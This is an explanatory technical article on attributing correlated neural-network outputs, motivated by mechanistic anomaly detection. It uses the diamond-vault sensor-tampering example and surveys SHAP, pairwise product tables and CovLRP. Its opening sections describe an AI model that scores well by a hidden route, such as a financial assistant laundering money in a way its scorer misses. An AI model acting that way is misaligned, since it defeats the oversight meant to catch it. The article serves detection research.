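# Explaining correlated outputs of neural networks on new inputs

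## What it means to explain outputs that vary together

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a body of example data. Many networks produce several outputs for each input, and those outputs often rise and fall together. For example, a weather model that predicts a hot day for one town will usually predict a hot day for a neighboring town. Explaining correlated outputs means finding what in the input or inside the network makes them vary together. AI safety researchers want to take an explanation that holds on the training data, apply it to a single new input, and learn whether the outputs agree there for the usual reason.

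Much of the theory comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. ARC's standard example involves a diamond.

### The diamond, the camera and the pressure plate

A diamond sits in a vault, on a pressure plate and in view of a camera. A network takes in a description of the situation and predicts both what the camera will show and what the plate will read. On most of the training data both predictions indicate that the diamond is in its place, and when a thief gets away with it both predictions change. The example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research note of 2022. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for the problem of getting at information that a network holds internally but does not put into its outputs.)

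Suppose that on a new input, both predictions again indicate a safe diamond. Perhaps nobody will try to steal it, or perhaps a robber will take it, hang a picture in front of the camera and leave a rock of the right weight on the plate. Making sensors show a good outcome that did not happen is called sensor tampering. The network may predict the readings perfectly in both situations, so we can't tell them apart from its outputs, which are identical. The situations differ only in how the network arrives at those outputs.

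*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turns the story into short computer programs. A "vault" object holds a "diamond" object, and three measurements record the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the vault's protector has separately altered the other two measurements. All three measurements still come out positive, but each now needs its own act of interference to explain it, whereas a real diamond would account for all three.

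The same problem arises outside the vault example. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (ARC, 2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a network performs well, but for a different reason than the one behind its good average performance in training. Its example is a financial assistant that scores well in training because it makes good financial decisions, then scores well on a new input because it launders money in a way the scoring doesn't detect. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag such inputs.

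Explaining why two outputs vary together, as well as why each takes the value it does, can pick out what they both depend on. From the normal reason for a single camera image alone, ARC sees no way to distinguish "the diamond is safe" from other events on the causal path to that image, such as "no robber came". A network whose training data contained no robberies might then treat a successful defence of the diamond as just as abnormal as tampering. With a camera and a plate, both readings depend on the diamond, so it can be identified as the point where their causal histories meet.

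ARC wants a mechanistic explanation of why the two predictions agree, which is an account of how these particular weights, run on this distribution of inputs, produce the pattern. Such an account should be possible without the training history, because once the weights are known, the history adds nothing to the calculation of what the network does. What ARC calls the teleological explanation is that the predictions agree because training fitted the network to reality, where readings from cameras and plates agree about diamonds. That explanation does not help, because it covers the tampered input equally well. There too, the network predicts what the sensors would really show.

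### Attribution and deviation

Attribution is the usual tool for explaining a single output. It divides a number the network produces into contributions from input features, such as pixels or words, or from internal components, such as individual neurons. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution to features and attribution to components as the same kind of problem.

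In a linear model, each feature's contribution to the output is its coefficient times its value, as The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* explains. If a model computes 5 + 3x + 2y, and the input has x = 2 and y = 1, then x contributes 6 and y contributes 2. These add up to 8, the difference between the output, 13, and the 5 that the model would return if both features were zero. A deep network passes its input through many layers of nonlinear operations, so it has no single coefficient for each feature, and there are several competing ways to replace it.

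The 5 in that example matters because crediting a feature with an effect means comparing the output with what it would have been otherwise, and somebody has to choose that alternative. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every additive method needs such a reference point, explicitly or not, and that no method is free of assumptions. Common choices are an input of all zeros, the average input, and inputs drawn from the training data. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects. Most methods measure associations relative to the chosen reference, not what would happen if someone intervened to change the feature.

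For outputs that vary together, the convenient reference is each output's average over the training data, written E[f] for an output f. The deviation on a new input x* is then f(x*) − E[f]. ARC states its detection problem as determining how much of this deviation the normal reasons account for and how much comes from novel ones. In a nonlinear network, the average output generally differs from the output on the average input, so using one or the other as the reference gives a different total to divide.

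### From covariance to a single input

Covariance is the standard measure of how far two quantities vary together. To compute it for outputs a and b, take both deviations on each training input, multiply them, and average the results:

Cov(a, b) = E[(a − E[a]) × (b − E[b])]

The covariance of two outputs is positive when they tend to lie on the same side of their averages and negative when they tend to lie on opposite sides. The covariance of an output with itself is its variance.

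In the vault example, suppose each output is 1 if it indicates a diamond and 0 if it does not, the diamond is in place on 90% of the training inputs, and both outputs are always right. Each average is then 0.9. When the diamond is in place, each deviation is 0.1 and their product is 0.01. When it is gone, each deviation is −0.9 and their product is 0.81. The covariance is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and nine-tenths of it comes from the thefts. With no thefts in the data, both outputs would be constant, the covariance would be zero and there would be nothing to explain. ARC therefore assumes, in stating the problem, that the output naturally varies on the training set.

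A single input has no covariance to speak of. One can apply the formula to a set containing just that input, but then each average equals the output itself, both deviations are zero, and the answer is zero whatever the network did. The remedy is to keep the averages from the training data and leave out the final averaging step. What remains is the product of deviations on that input:

(a(x*) − E[a]) × (b(x*) − E[b])

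The covariance of two outputs is the product of their deviations from their means, averaged over the training data. Each training input therefore contributes its own product to the covariance, and a new input's product, computed with the same means, is on the same scale.

Other per-input quantities, such as a × b − E[a] × E[b], have the same average as the product of deviations. But adding a constant to one of the outputs, for example by measuring temperature from a different zero, changes the value of a × b − E[a] × E[b] on a particular input and leaves the product of deviations unchanged. That seems a good enough reason to prefer the product of deviations.

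Neuroscientists already do something very similar. They commonly measure the connection between two brain regions by the correlation of their activity over a scan. *High-amplitude network co-fluctuations linked to variation in hormone concentrations* breaks this correlation down by moment. At each moment, it divides each region's deviation from its mean activity by that region's standard deviation, then multiplies the two results. The average of these products over the scan is exactly the original correlation; without the division, it would be the covariance. *Human cortex organizes dynamic co-fluctuations along sensation-association axis* uses the same decomposition. The procedure shows when the two regions' activity moved together, but not why.

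The same goes for a network's outputs. Two unrelated outputs will have a nonzero product on almost every input, but the positive and negative products cancel in the average. In the vault, a tampered input on which both outputs are 1 has a product of 0.01, the same as an untampered one. To get further, we have to divide the product into parts.

### An example with three variables

Let the camera output be a = s + u and the plate output be b = s + v. The term s is a common cause, meaning that it influences both outputs, and the natural candidate for it is the state of the diamond. The other two terms affect one sensor each. For example, u might be glare on the lens and v a sticky spring under the plate. All three terms are independent with mean 0, so a and b are deviations from their means. Over the training data, s has variance 1, while u and v each have variance 0.01.

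Multiplying out gives four terms:

a × b = s×s + s×v + u×s + u×v

Over the training data, the s×s term averages to the variance of s, which is 1. Each other term is the product of two independent quantities with mean 0, so it averages to 0. So Cov(a, b) = Var(s) = 1, and s accounts for all of the covariance. Each output has variance 1.01, so the correlation is about 0.99.

Now compare three new inputs. On all of them a = 2 and b = 2.

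| Case | s | u | v | s×s | s×v + u×s | u×v | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In case A, the term that explains the training covariance accounts for the entire product. In case B, it contributes nothing, and the sensors agree only because of disturbances that had almost no effect in training. A test that uses only a and b cannot distinguish the cases, because both readings are 2 in each case. Nor would a reading of 2 stand out as unusual, since it is only about two standard deviations from the average.

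The disturbances in case B are nonetheless very unusual. A disturbance of 2 is twenty times the standard deviation of u. Whatever the shape of the distributions, Chebyshev's inequality (a general bound on how often a quantity can stray far from its mean) limits disturbances that large to 0.25% of inputs for each sensor. If u and v are independent, both will be that large on at most one input in 160,000. Such a coincidence is possible, but it is more natural to suspect that u and v are no longer independent and that something is now affecting both, such as a robber tampering with both sensors.

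People may reasonably disagree about case C. The common cause s supplies half of each output, but the s×s term supplies only a quarter of the product. Another half of the product comes from the mixed terms, each of which multiplies s by a disturbance. Splitting each mixed term equally between its two factors would credit s with half of the product. But the mixed terms contributed nothing to the covariance in training, so an explanation of that covariance gives no basis for choosing how to split them.

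These shares can also mislead when read as percentages, because a small share is a reason for suspicion only when the product is large. Suppose s = 0 and u = v = 0.1. The s×s term supplies none of the product, as in case B, but the product is only 0.01 and the disturbances are of ordinary size, so nothing is wrong with the input.

The example is also easier than a real case because s, u and v are given. With a real network, we have the weights, inputs and outputs, and we have to find the common cause from them.

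### Four approaches and what divides them

One approach is to explain each output separately, using any attribution method for single outputs. Shapley values, which divide credit among features by a rule from game theory, are among the best known. In case B, this approach would attribute a to u and b to v, but readers would have to notice for themselves that the two explanations share no cause.

Another approach is to attribute the product of deviations to pairs of features, as in the table. This makes the joint part explicit, but it produces many more terms and requires decisions like the one in case C.

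ARC prefers to trace the covariance through the network, from the variance of an internal quantity such as s to the covariance of the outputs. The simplest version of this is covariance propagation, which computes means and covariances layer by layer from the weights.

The remaining approach uses no explanation and statistically compares the network's internal activity on the new input with its activity on normal inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says this might flag outputs produced for abnormal reasons without a satisfactory description of the mechanisms, although one would still need to be confident about what counts as a single mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a related method, in which a defender judges a new input against a trusted set using influence functions, which measure how far two samples depend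 on the same weights.

These approaches differ in three ways. The first is whether the explanation can be applied to a single input. Var(s) = 1 is a fact about the training data, so using it to reach a verdict on case B takes an extra step. The second is whether the explanation can be checked against the explanations of the single outputs. ARC's two-sensor test, for instance, looks for inputs on which one can explain the camera and plate readings individually without explaining their agreement. The third is whether the explanation shows why the network produced its outputs or only provides a calculation with the correct result.

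The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is hopeful about the last of these but has no theorem. In June 2026 one of its researchers, speaking for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, wrote of mechanistic anomaly detection that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that work on it had mostly been set aside for now. ARC's returning executive director, in *returning to arc*, still expects explanations of regularities to help define training objectives in terms of what causes those regularities. He adds that ARC has spent little time on this lately because he thinks finding the explanations will probably be the harder problem.

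## Explaining each output separately

The simplest approach is to explain the camera prediction and the plate prediction separately. There is a good case for this. Each output is a function of the input, so if we know why the camera output is 2 and why the plate output is 2, it may seem that nothing about their agreement is left to explain. There is also now a proof that, for one of the most widely used families of attribution methods, an explanation of several outputs must take this form to keep the properties that made the methods attractive.

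### The Shapley value and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. A function G gives the payoff G(S) that the members of a coalition S can obtain together, and the empty coalition gets nothing. A player's Shapley value is the amount the payoff rises when that player joins the coalition, averaged over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time.

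Suppose player 1 alone can earn 4, player 2 alone can earn 2, and the two together can earn 10. If player 1 joins first, player 1 adds 4 and player 2 adds 6. If player 2 joins first, player 2 adds 2 and player 1 adds 8. The averages are 6 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. For n players, the credit of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ G(S ∪ {i}) − G(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

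This is the only rule that satisfies four requirements, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' credits add up to the payoff of all the players together.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets no credit.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of that player's credits in the two games.

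SHAP (short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations") applies the rule to a model's output f on an input x. The features are the players. The payoff of a set of features is the amount by which the expected output moves from its overall average once we know the values of those features:

G(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]

Here X is a random input from the reference data, and X_S = x_S means that X and x have the same values for the features in S. When S contains every feature, G(S) is the output's deviation, f(x) − E[f(X)]. By efficiency, the SHAP values of all the features add up to this deviation.

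### Why the axioms keep outputs apart

People usually apply SHAP to a network with several outputs by running it on each output separately. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, asked whether this is only a convention. They made the payoff of each coalition a vector with one entry per output and applied the four axioms to these vectors. It is not obvious in advance that a rule that satisfies the axioms must treat the outputs separately. For instance, if the camera and plate outputs both depend on the same feature, we might want to give that feature more credit in both explanations.

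They proved that the ordinary Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms, and that a feature's credit for one output therefore depends only on the payoffs in that output.

To prove this, we first use additivity to split the vector game into one game per output, each with a payoff of zero in all the other outputs. Each of these is a weighted sum of "unanimity games", in which a coalition gets a fixed payoff if it contains every member of some set T, and nothing otherwise. By additivity again, we only need to know what the rule does with a unanimity game whose payoff is, say, 1 in the camera output and 0 in the plate output, written (1, 0). Players outside T add nothing to any coalition, so each of them gets (0, 0). Players inside T are interchangeable, so they all get the same vector, and these vectors must add up to (1, 0). If T has four members, each gets (1/4, 0). No player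 gets credit in the plate output from this game, so when we add the games back together, each output's credits depend only on that output's payoffs. These credits satisfy Shapley's original axioms, so they must be Shapley values.

One rule that couples the outputs starts with each feature's Shapley credit for the camera, then adds half the difference between that feature's credit for the plate and the average credit for the plate across all features. These adjustments sum to zero, so the credits still add up to the camera's deviation. The rule also satisfies symmetry and additivity. But it breaks the dummy axiom, because a feature with no effect on either output gets a nonzero credit for the camera whenever the plate output differs from its average. That seems a lot to give up for a joint explanation.

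Biccari and colleagues present the result as conditional. Someone may be able to mix the outputs by requiring efficiency only for a weighted combination of them, giving up additivity, or adding a ranking of the outputs by importance.

### The biomedical experiment

The same paper compares networks trained on several outputs with networks trained on one. The data contain 75 numerical measurements, mostly from blood tests, for each of 15,931 people. The researchers removed some highly correlated measurements and trained networks to predict a person's age, sex and MetSCORE, a measure of metabolic risk. One network predicted all three from a shared internal layer, and three others of the same design each predicted one.

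Training the joint network took 89 seconds, compared with 249 seconds for the three single-output networks combined, and peak memory was almost the same. The joint network was somewhat worse at predicting age and nearly as good at predicting the other two outputs. The researchers then computed approximate SHAP values with a tool called DeepExplainer and compared feature importance between the two kinds of network.

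| Target | Accuracy, separate networks | Accuracy, joint network | Cosine similarity of importances | Rank correlation of importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² = 0.653 | R² = 0.621 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | R² = 0.817 | R² = 0.812 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 95.0% correct | 94.9% correct | 0.974 | 0.864 |

(R² is the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. A cosine similarity or rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.)

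These results suggest that joint training changed little about which measurements matter overall. They do not test the theorem, which concerns the explanations of a single model and needs no experiment. Biccari and colleagues attribute the agreement to a bound they prove: if the outputs of two models never differ by more than some amount, their SHAP values for the same input never differ by more than twice that amount. This is plausible, but the experiment does not measure the largest difference between the networks' outputs. The time saved was in training, and the timings don't cover calculating the explanations.

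### What correlated inputs do to the credits

Separate explanations can still have features in common, and it is tempting to read a shared feature as a common cause. Correlated inputs make that risky. Biccari and colleagues work out the case of a linear model whose inputs follow a joint normal distribution. If the inputs are independent, a feature's credit is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. If they are correlated, its credit can depend on the deviations of all the features:

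φᵢ = Bᵀ Mᵢ (x − μ)

B contains the model's coefficients, μ contains the means of the inputs, and Mᵢ is a matrix calculated from the covariances of the inputs. Mᵢ is the same for every output because it does not depend on B.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. The network copies x₁ to output a and x₂ to output b. On a new input, x₁ and x₂ are both 1. If we learn x₁ first, the expected value of a rises from 0 to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. If we learn x₂ first, the expected value of a rises to 0.8, and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a credit of 0.6 for output a and x₂ a credit of 0.4, although the network does not use x₂ to compute a. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because x₂ carries information about a and so counts as a contributing player.

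For output b, the credits are swapped. Two features therefore receive credit in both explanations, although the network uses neither of them for both outputs. The overlap reflects the correlation between the inputs, which accounts for all of the 0.8 covariance between a and b. But explaining each output separately does not distinguish this correlation in the data from a common cause inside the network.

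### What the theorem leaves open

Shapley values are linear, so once we have them for outputs a and b, we can get them for a + b, a − b or any other weighted sum by taking the same weighted sum of the Shapley values. This does not work for nonlinear functions of the outputs, so the choice of what to explain matters more for those.

*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) argues against explaining each class probability separately, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and their relative sizes are what matter. The method "adds" two probability distributions by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1. Each feature's contribution is itself a distribution, and adding all the contributions to a baseline in this way gives the prediction.

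This method is consistent with the theorem of Biccari and colleagues. It amounts to taking logarithms of ratios of the probabilities and calculating an ordinary Shapley value for each, so it still explains each output separately, but the outputs are these logarithms instead of the probabilities. Noé and colleagues also state that linearity, symmetry and efficiency are enough to make their rule unique. An equal split among all the features also satisfies those three, so uniqueness needs the dummy axiom here too.

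The product of deviations is another nonlinear function of the outputs. It is a single number for each input, so we can apply SHAP to it directly, and the credits satisfy all four axioms. We could also attach the product to the network as a third output. Under the theorem, we would then have to explain the camera, the plate and the product separately, and the explanation of the product would be about the pair.

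Biccari and colleagues write that no "joint-output Shapley attribution rule" exists, but their theorem shows this only for rules that move credit between the entries of a vector. It is no reason to avoid explaining a quantity calculated from two outputs. Their list of open problems includes finding formulations that capture dependencies between outputs.

### The three vault cases

Let's return to the example in which a = s + u and b = s + v, and treat s, u and v as the features. The features are independent and the outputs are linear in them, so the SHAP value of each feature is its term in the sum.

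| Case | Credits for the camera output a | Credits for the plate output b |
|---|---|---|
| A | s: 2 | s: 2 |
| B | u: 2 | v: 2 |
| C | s: 1, u: 1 | s: 1, v: 1 |

The separate explanations distinguish the three cases, which the outputs alone could not. In case B, the credit of 2 for u is alarming even without reference to the plate, because u is normally tiny. A monitor that compared each credit with its usual range would catch case B without a joint explanation.

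That success depends on the disturbances normally being small. Suppose instead that u and v each have variance 1 in training, like s. A credit of 2 for either one is then only two standard deviations from its mean, so neither explanation looks odd on its own. But it is unusual for both to happen at once. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, both will be 2 or more on about one input in 1,900. To notice this, we have to consider the two explanations together and ask whether the agreement has its usual source.

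Neither explanation contains that usual source. The covariance of a and b in training comes from s, but the explanation of a would be the same if the network had no plate output. The opening argument for separate explanations falls short because knowing why each output is 2 tells us why they are equal on this input, but not why they usually rise and fall together. We therefore can't say whether the usual source also makes them equal here.

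A real network's input features would not include s, and SHAP values can't show whether the network computes s internally, because they depend only on the function from inputs to outputs and on the reference data. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways get the same SHAP values, even if only one of them represents the diamond internally.

### A score that combines the outputs

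Some methods combine outputs but don't satisfy the Shapley axioms. One is based on the Correlation Impact Ratio (CIR), a score for single outputs that Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues define in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025). For each example in a dataset, CIR multiplies the feature's deviation from a central value by the output's deviation from its own central value. If N is the sum of these products and D is the sum of their absolute values, the score is ½(1 + N/D). It is 1 if the feature and the output are always on the same side of their central values, 0 if they are always on opposite sides, and ½ if the products sum to zero.

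The multi-output version comes from *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026). This version calculates a score between the feature and each output, then takes a weighted average of the scores, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or they can be larger for outputs that are more strongly related to the feature. Such an average does not reliably identify common causes, because with equal weights, a feature that scores 0.8 for the camera and 0 for the plate gets 0.4 overall, the same as a feature that scores 0.4 for both.

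The 2026 definition has a more basic problem. It replaces the earlier formula with one that uses only the mean and spread of the feature and of the output, so it can't detect whether they vary together. In the paper's own worked example, the feature values are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, the outputs are 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.5, and the score is 0.426. Reversing the order of the outputs changes the correlation from 0.96 to −0.80, but the score is still 0.426. The proof that the score rises with covariance uses a different expression, essentially the squared correlation, which is probably the intended formula.

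In an experiment on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, Sengupta and colleagues couple the outputs more directly. The model is a logistic regression classifier, which is simpler than a neural network and has one output for each digit. For each pixel, they use the covariances among these ten outputs to find a combination of outputs closely related to that pixel's brightness. When they mix the outputs with one another and recalculate the scores, the new ranking of the pixels has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the original. In a separate comparison, the rank correlation was 0.81, against 0.72 for SHAP. The calculation took only 1.08 times as long as the single-output version. This is evidence that the ranking is stable and takes little extra computation, but the experiment does not test whether it identifies what makes the outputs vary together.

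The score describes a dataset. Sengupta and colleagues call their target "global attribution" and note that their map for a set of cat and dog photographs shows average evidence and can hide the details of individual images. The scores also violate efficiency, because they don't add up to any output's deviation on a particular input.

In the vault example, with squared correlation as the measure and equal weights, s scores about 0.99 over the training data, while u and v score about 0.005 each. (The 2026 formula as printed would give all three a score of 0, because every mean is 0.) Ranking s first is correct for the training data, where s is the main source of both outputs. But the ranking is the same for every new input, so s also comes first in case B, where it is 0 and contributes nothing to either output.

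## Attributing the product of two outputs to pairs of features

To tell case A from case B, we need to divide up a number that is defined for a single input and depends on both outputs. The product of the two outputs' deviations is the obvious candidate, and it divides most naturally into contributions from pairs of features.

### Why a product goes to pairs

Suppose we have a per-output explanation for each sensor. One divides the camera output's deviation into contributions a₁, a₂ and so on, one for each feature. The other divides the plate output's deviation into b₁, b₂ and so on. Multiplying the two deviations gives

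(Σᵢ aᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ

Each term on the right has one factor from each explanation, so it belongs to a pair of features. With d features, we can arrange the terms in a d × d table, where entry (i, j) is aᵢ × bⱼ. The entries add up to the product of the two outputs. A diagonal entry such as (s, s) is nonzero only if the same feature gets credit for both outputs. An off-diagonal entry such as (u, v) combines the effect of u on the camera with the effect of v on the plate.

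In the vault example, the camera output depends on s and u and the plate output depends on s and v, so at most four entries are nonzero:

| Case | (s, s) | (s, v) | (u, s) | (u, v) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The order within a pair matters because (u, v) and (v, u) involve different routes to the sensors. Some methods lose this order. For example, *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) scores pairs by applying an attribution method to a function twice, which gives (u, v) and (v, u) the same value. Applying this to the product would show that u and v acted together, but not which of them reached the camera.

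For a single input, the table only rearranges the two lists of credits. But each entry is on the scale of the product, so we can compare it with the covariance in training. The diagonal also shows which features get credit in both explanations.

### Collapsing the table to single features

A table with d² entries is hard to read, so people often want one number per feature. The Shapley value provides one. Let the payoff of a coalition be the product we would get if only its members contributed and all other features sat at their means. When feature i joins a coalition S, the product rises by

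aᵢbᵢ + aᵢ × (sum of bⱼ over S) + bᵢ × (sum of aⱼ over S)

In a random joining order, any other feature j comes before i half the time. The average rise is therefore

φᵢ = aᵢbᵢ + ½ Σ (aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ), where the sum runs over all j other than i.

Each feature gets its own diagonal entry plus half of every off-diagonal entry that involves it. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proves more generally that a feature's Shapley value is its individual effect plus half of its interaction with each of the other features.

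| Case | s | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(SHAP's usual payoff averages over the absent features instead of fixing them at their means. That lowers the credit of s by its variance, 1, in every case, and the credits then add up to 3, which is the product minus the covariance. This difference is a Wick product.)

The formula also simplifies to φᵢ = ½(aᵢB + bᵢA), where A and B are the total deviations of the two outputs. In the vault cases both deviations are 2, so each feature's collapsed credit is aᵢ + bᵢ, which we could have calculated from the separate explanations without making a table.

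We wanted a joint explanation in order to find common causes, but the collapse can hide whether a disturbance is one. In a second network, for example, both disturbances reach both sensors, so a and b each equal s + ½u + ½v. On the input from case B, where s = 0 and u = v = 2, both outputs are again 2. The table now has a 1 in each of (u, u), (u, v), (v, u) and (v, v), and the collapse again gives u and v a credit of 2 each. But u and v are common causes of the two readings in this network and not in the original one.

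The formula gives the true Shapley value of the product only if each output is a sum of separate contributions. Let a = x₁x₂ and b = x₁, with both inputs equal to 1 and a reference of 0. The credits for a are ½ and ½, and b gives all its credit to x₁, so collapsing the table gives x₁ a credit of ¾ and x₂ a credit of ¼. But the product is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so its actual Shapley values are ½ and ½. The outputs of deep networks are rarely such sums, so the table usually depends on how the per-output method divided the interactions within each output.

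### Explaining the variance of an ensemble

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of table for a different purpose, to find which features cause the networks in an ensemble to disagree. An ensemble is a group of M networks that all predict the same thing, and the variance of their predictions on a given input is a common measure of uncertainty.

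If yₘ is the prediction of network m and ȳ is the average prediction, the variance is

V = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Multiplying out the square turns V into a weighted sum of products yₘyₙ. The weight is 1/M − 1/M² when m and n are the same network and −1/M² when they are different. If we assume that the attribution of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the attributions, we only need a rule for a single product. Bley and colleagues use the rule above, explaining each prediction separately and then multiplying the credits pair by pair. In the weighted sum of the resulting tables, entry (i, j) is the covariance, across the M networks, between the credit of feature i and the credit of feature j.

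For example, suppose one network gives its two features credits of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. The predictions are 4 and 3, with a variance of 0.25. The average credits are 2 and 1.5, and the covariance table is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The entries add up to 0.25. The networks differ a lot on feature 1, but their difference on feature 2 has the opposite sign and cancels part of it.

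The entries in the table add up to the variance if each network's credits add up to its prediction. If a feature gets no credit in any network, its whole row and column are zero.

Any attribution method can supply the credits. CovLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's value back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it. CovGI uses Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature.

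Bley and colleagues tested both on seven regression datasets, including house prices, wine quality and electricity prices. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took the 100 test inputs with the highest variance. They removed features one by one, starting with the feature the explanation ranked highest, and recorded the variance after each removal. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. They repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets different predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its neurons.

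Because the test needs a ranking of single features, they had to reduce each table to a list. They did this either by keeping only the diagonal or by splitting the off-diagonal entries equally, as in the collapse above. These are the average scores over the seven datasets:

| Method | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, collapsed | 0.284 | 0.382 |
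| CovGI, diagonal only | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, collapsed | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient × Input applied directly to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

(Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. Sensitivity analysis uses only the slopes at the actual input.)

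CovLRP with the diagonal has the best average in both columns. Its lead over ordinary LRP is modest. On kin8nm, one of the seven datasets, sampled Shapley values did better with the ten networks (0.357 against 0.375). The collapsed version of CovGI did slightly worse than ordinary Gradient × Input.

Discarding the off-diagonal entries helps, which is a little surprising. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and become unreliable as removing features moves the input further from the original. They may be right, but a test that ranks single features does not measure whether an off-diagonal entry is correct for its pair, and in case B the only nonzero entry is off the diagonal.

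The paper has one encouraging example of such entries in use. For an ensemble that forecast German electricity prices, the tables for three stormy days in February 2020 had large entries around midnight for pairs of high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues guessed that the gap between demand and renewable production was driving the uncertainty. Over the whole month, the variance did tend to be higher when the gap was small.

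### From ensemble members to outputs

CovLRP computes the covariance across the members of an ensemble on one input, not across the training data or different outputs. When the networks have several outputs, such as the 24 hourly prices in the electricity forecast, Bley and colleagues explain the variance of each output separately and add up the tables, so no entry includes the covariance between credit for one output and credit for another.

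We can put the camera and plate outputs in the place of two ensemble members. The variance of two numbers a and b is ((a − b)/2)², which here measures how much the sensors disagree. It is 0 in all three vault cases, but the table's entries differ between cases A and B. In case A every entry is 0, because the two explanations are identical. In case B the entries at (u, u) and (v, v) are 1, and those at (u, v) and (v, u) are −1, so the table shows that the sensors agree because of different features. This method only works if the outputs are in comparable units, and it doesn't use any information about what normally makes them vary together.

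To explain their covariance, we have to average over inputs instead. Let aᵢ(x) be the credit of feature i for output a on input x, minus the average of that credit over the training data, and define bⱼ(x) in the same way for output b. The table for x has entries aᵢ(x)bⱼ(x), which add up to the product of deviations on x. Averaging the tables over the training data gives

E[aᵢ(x)bⱼ(x)] = Cov(aᵢ, bⱼ)

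and these entries add up to Cov(a, b). In the vault, the averaged table has a 1 at (s, s) and 0 everywhere else.

This table is no longer symmetric, because the row credits and the column credits belong to different outputs. Its diagonal entries are no longer variances and can be negative, as when a feature raises the camera output and lowers the plate output. The table also needs the training data, because one network gives only one camera output and one plate output for each input. An ensemble makes several predictions for each input, so it has a variance even on a single input.

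### Explaining the similarity of two inputs

The most developed work on attributing products concerns models that compare two inputs. Such a model turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, then multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results to get a similarity score. Since every number in an embedding is a network output, the score is a sum of products of outputs. The two factors in each product come from different inputs, such as two photographs, whereas in the vault they come from the same input, but the algebra is the same.

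*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method that passes the similarity score back through the network from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons in the layer below. Eberle and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a much simpler procedure, which runs LRP on each number in the two embeddings, multiplies the credits pair by pair, and adds up the resulting tables. For networks that use a common type of layer and have no constant terms, the entries in the final table add up exactly to the similarity score.

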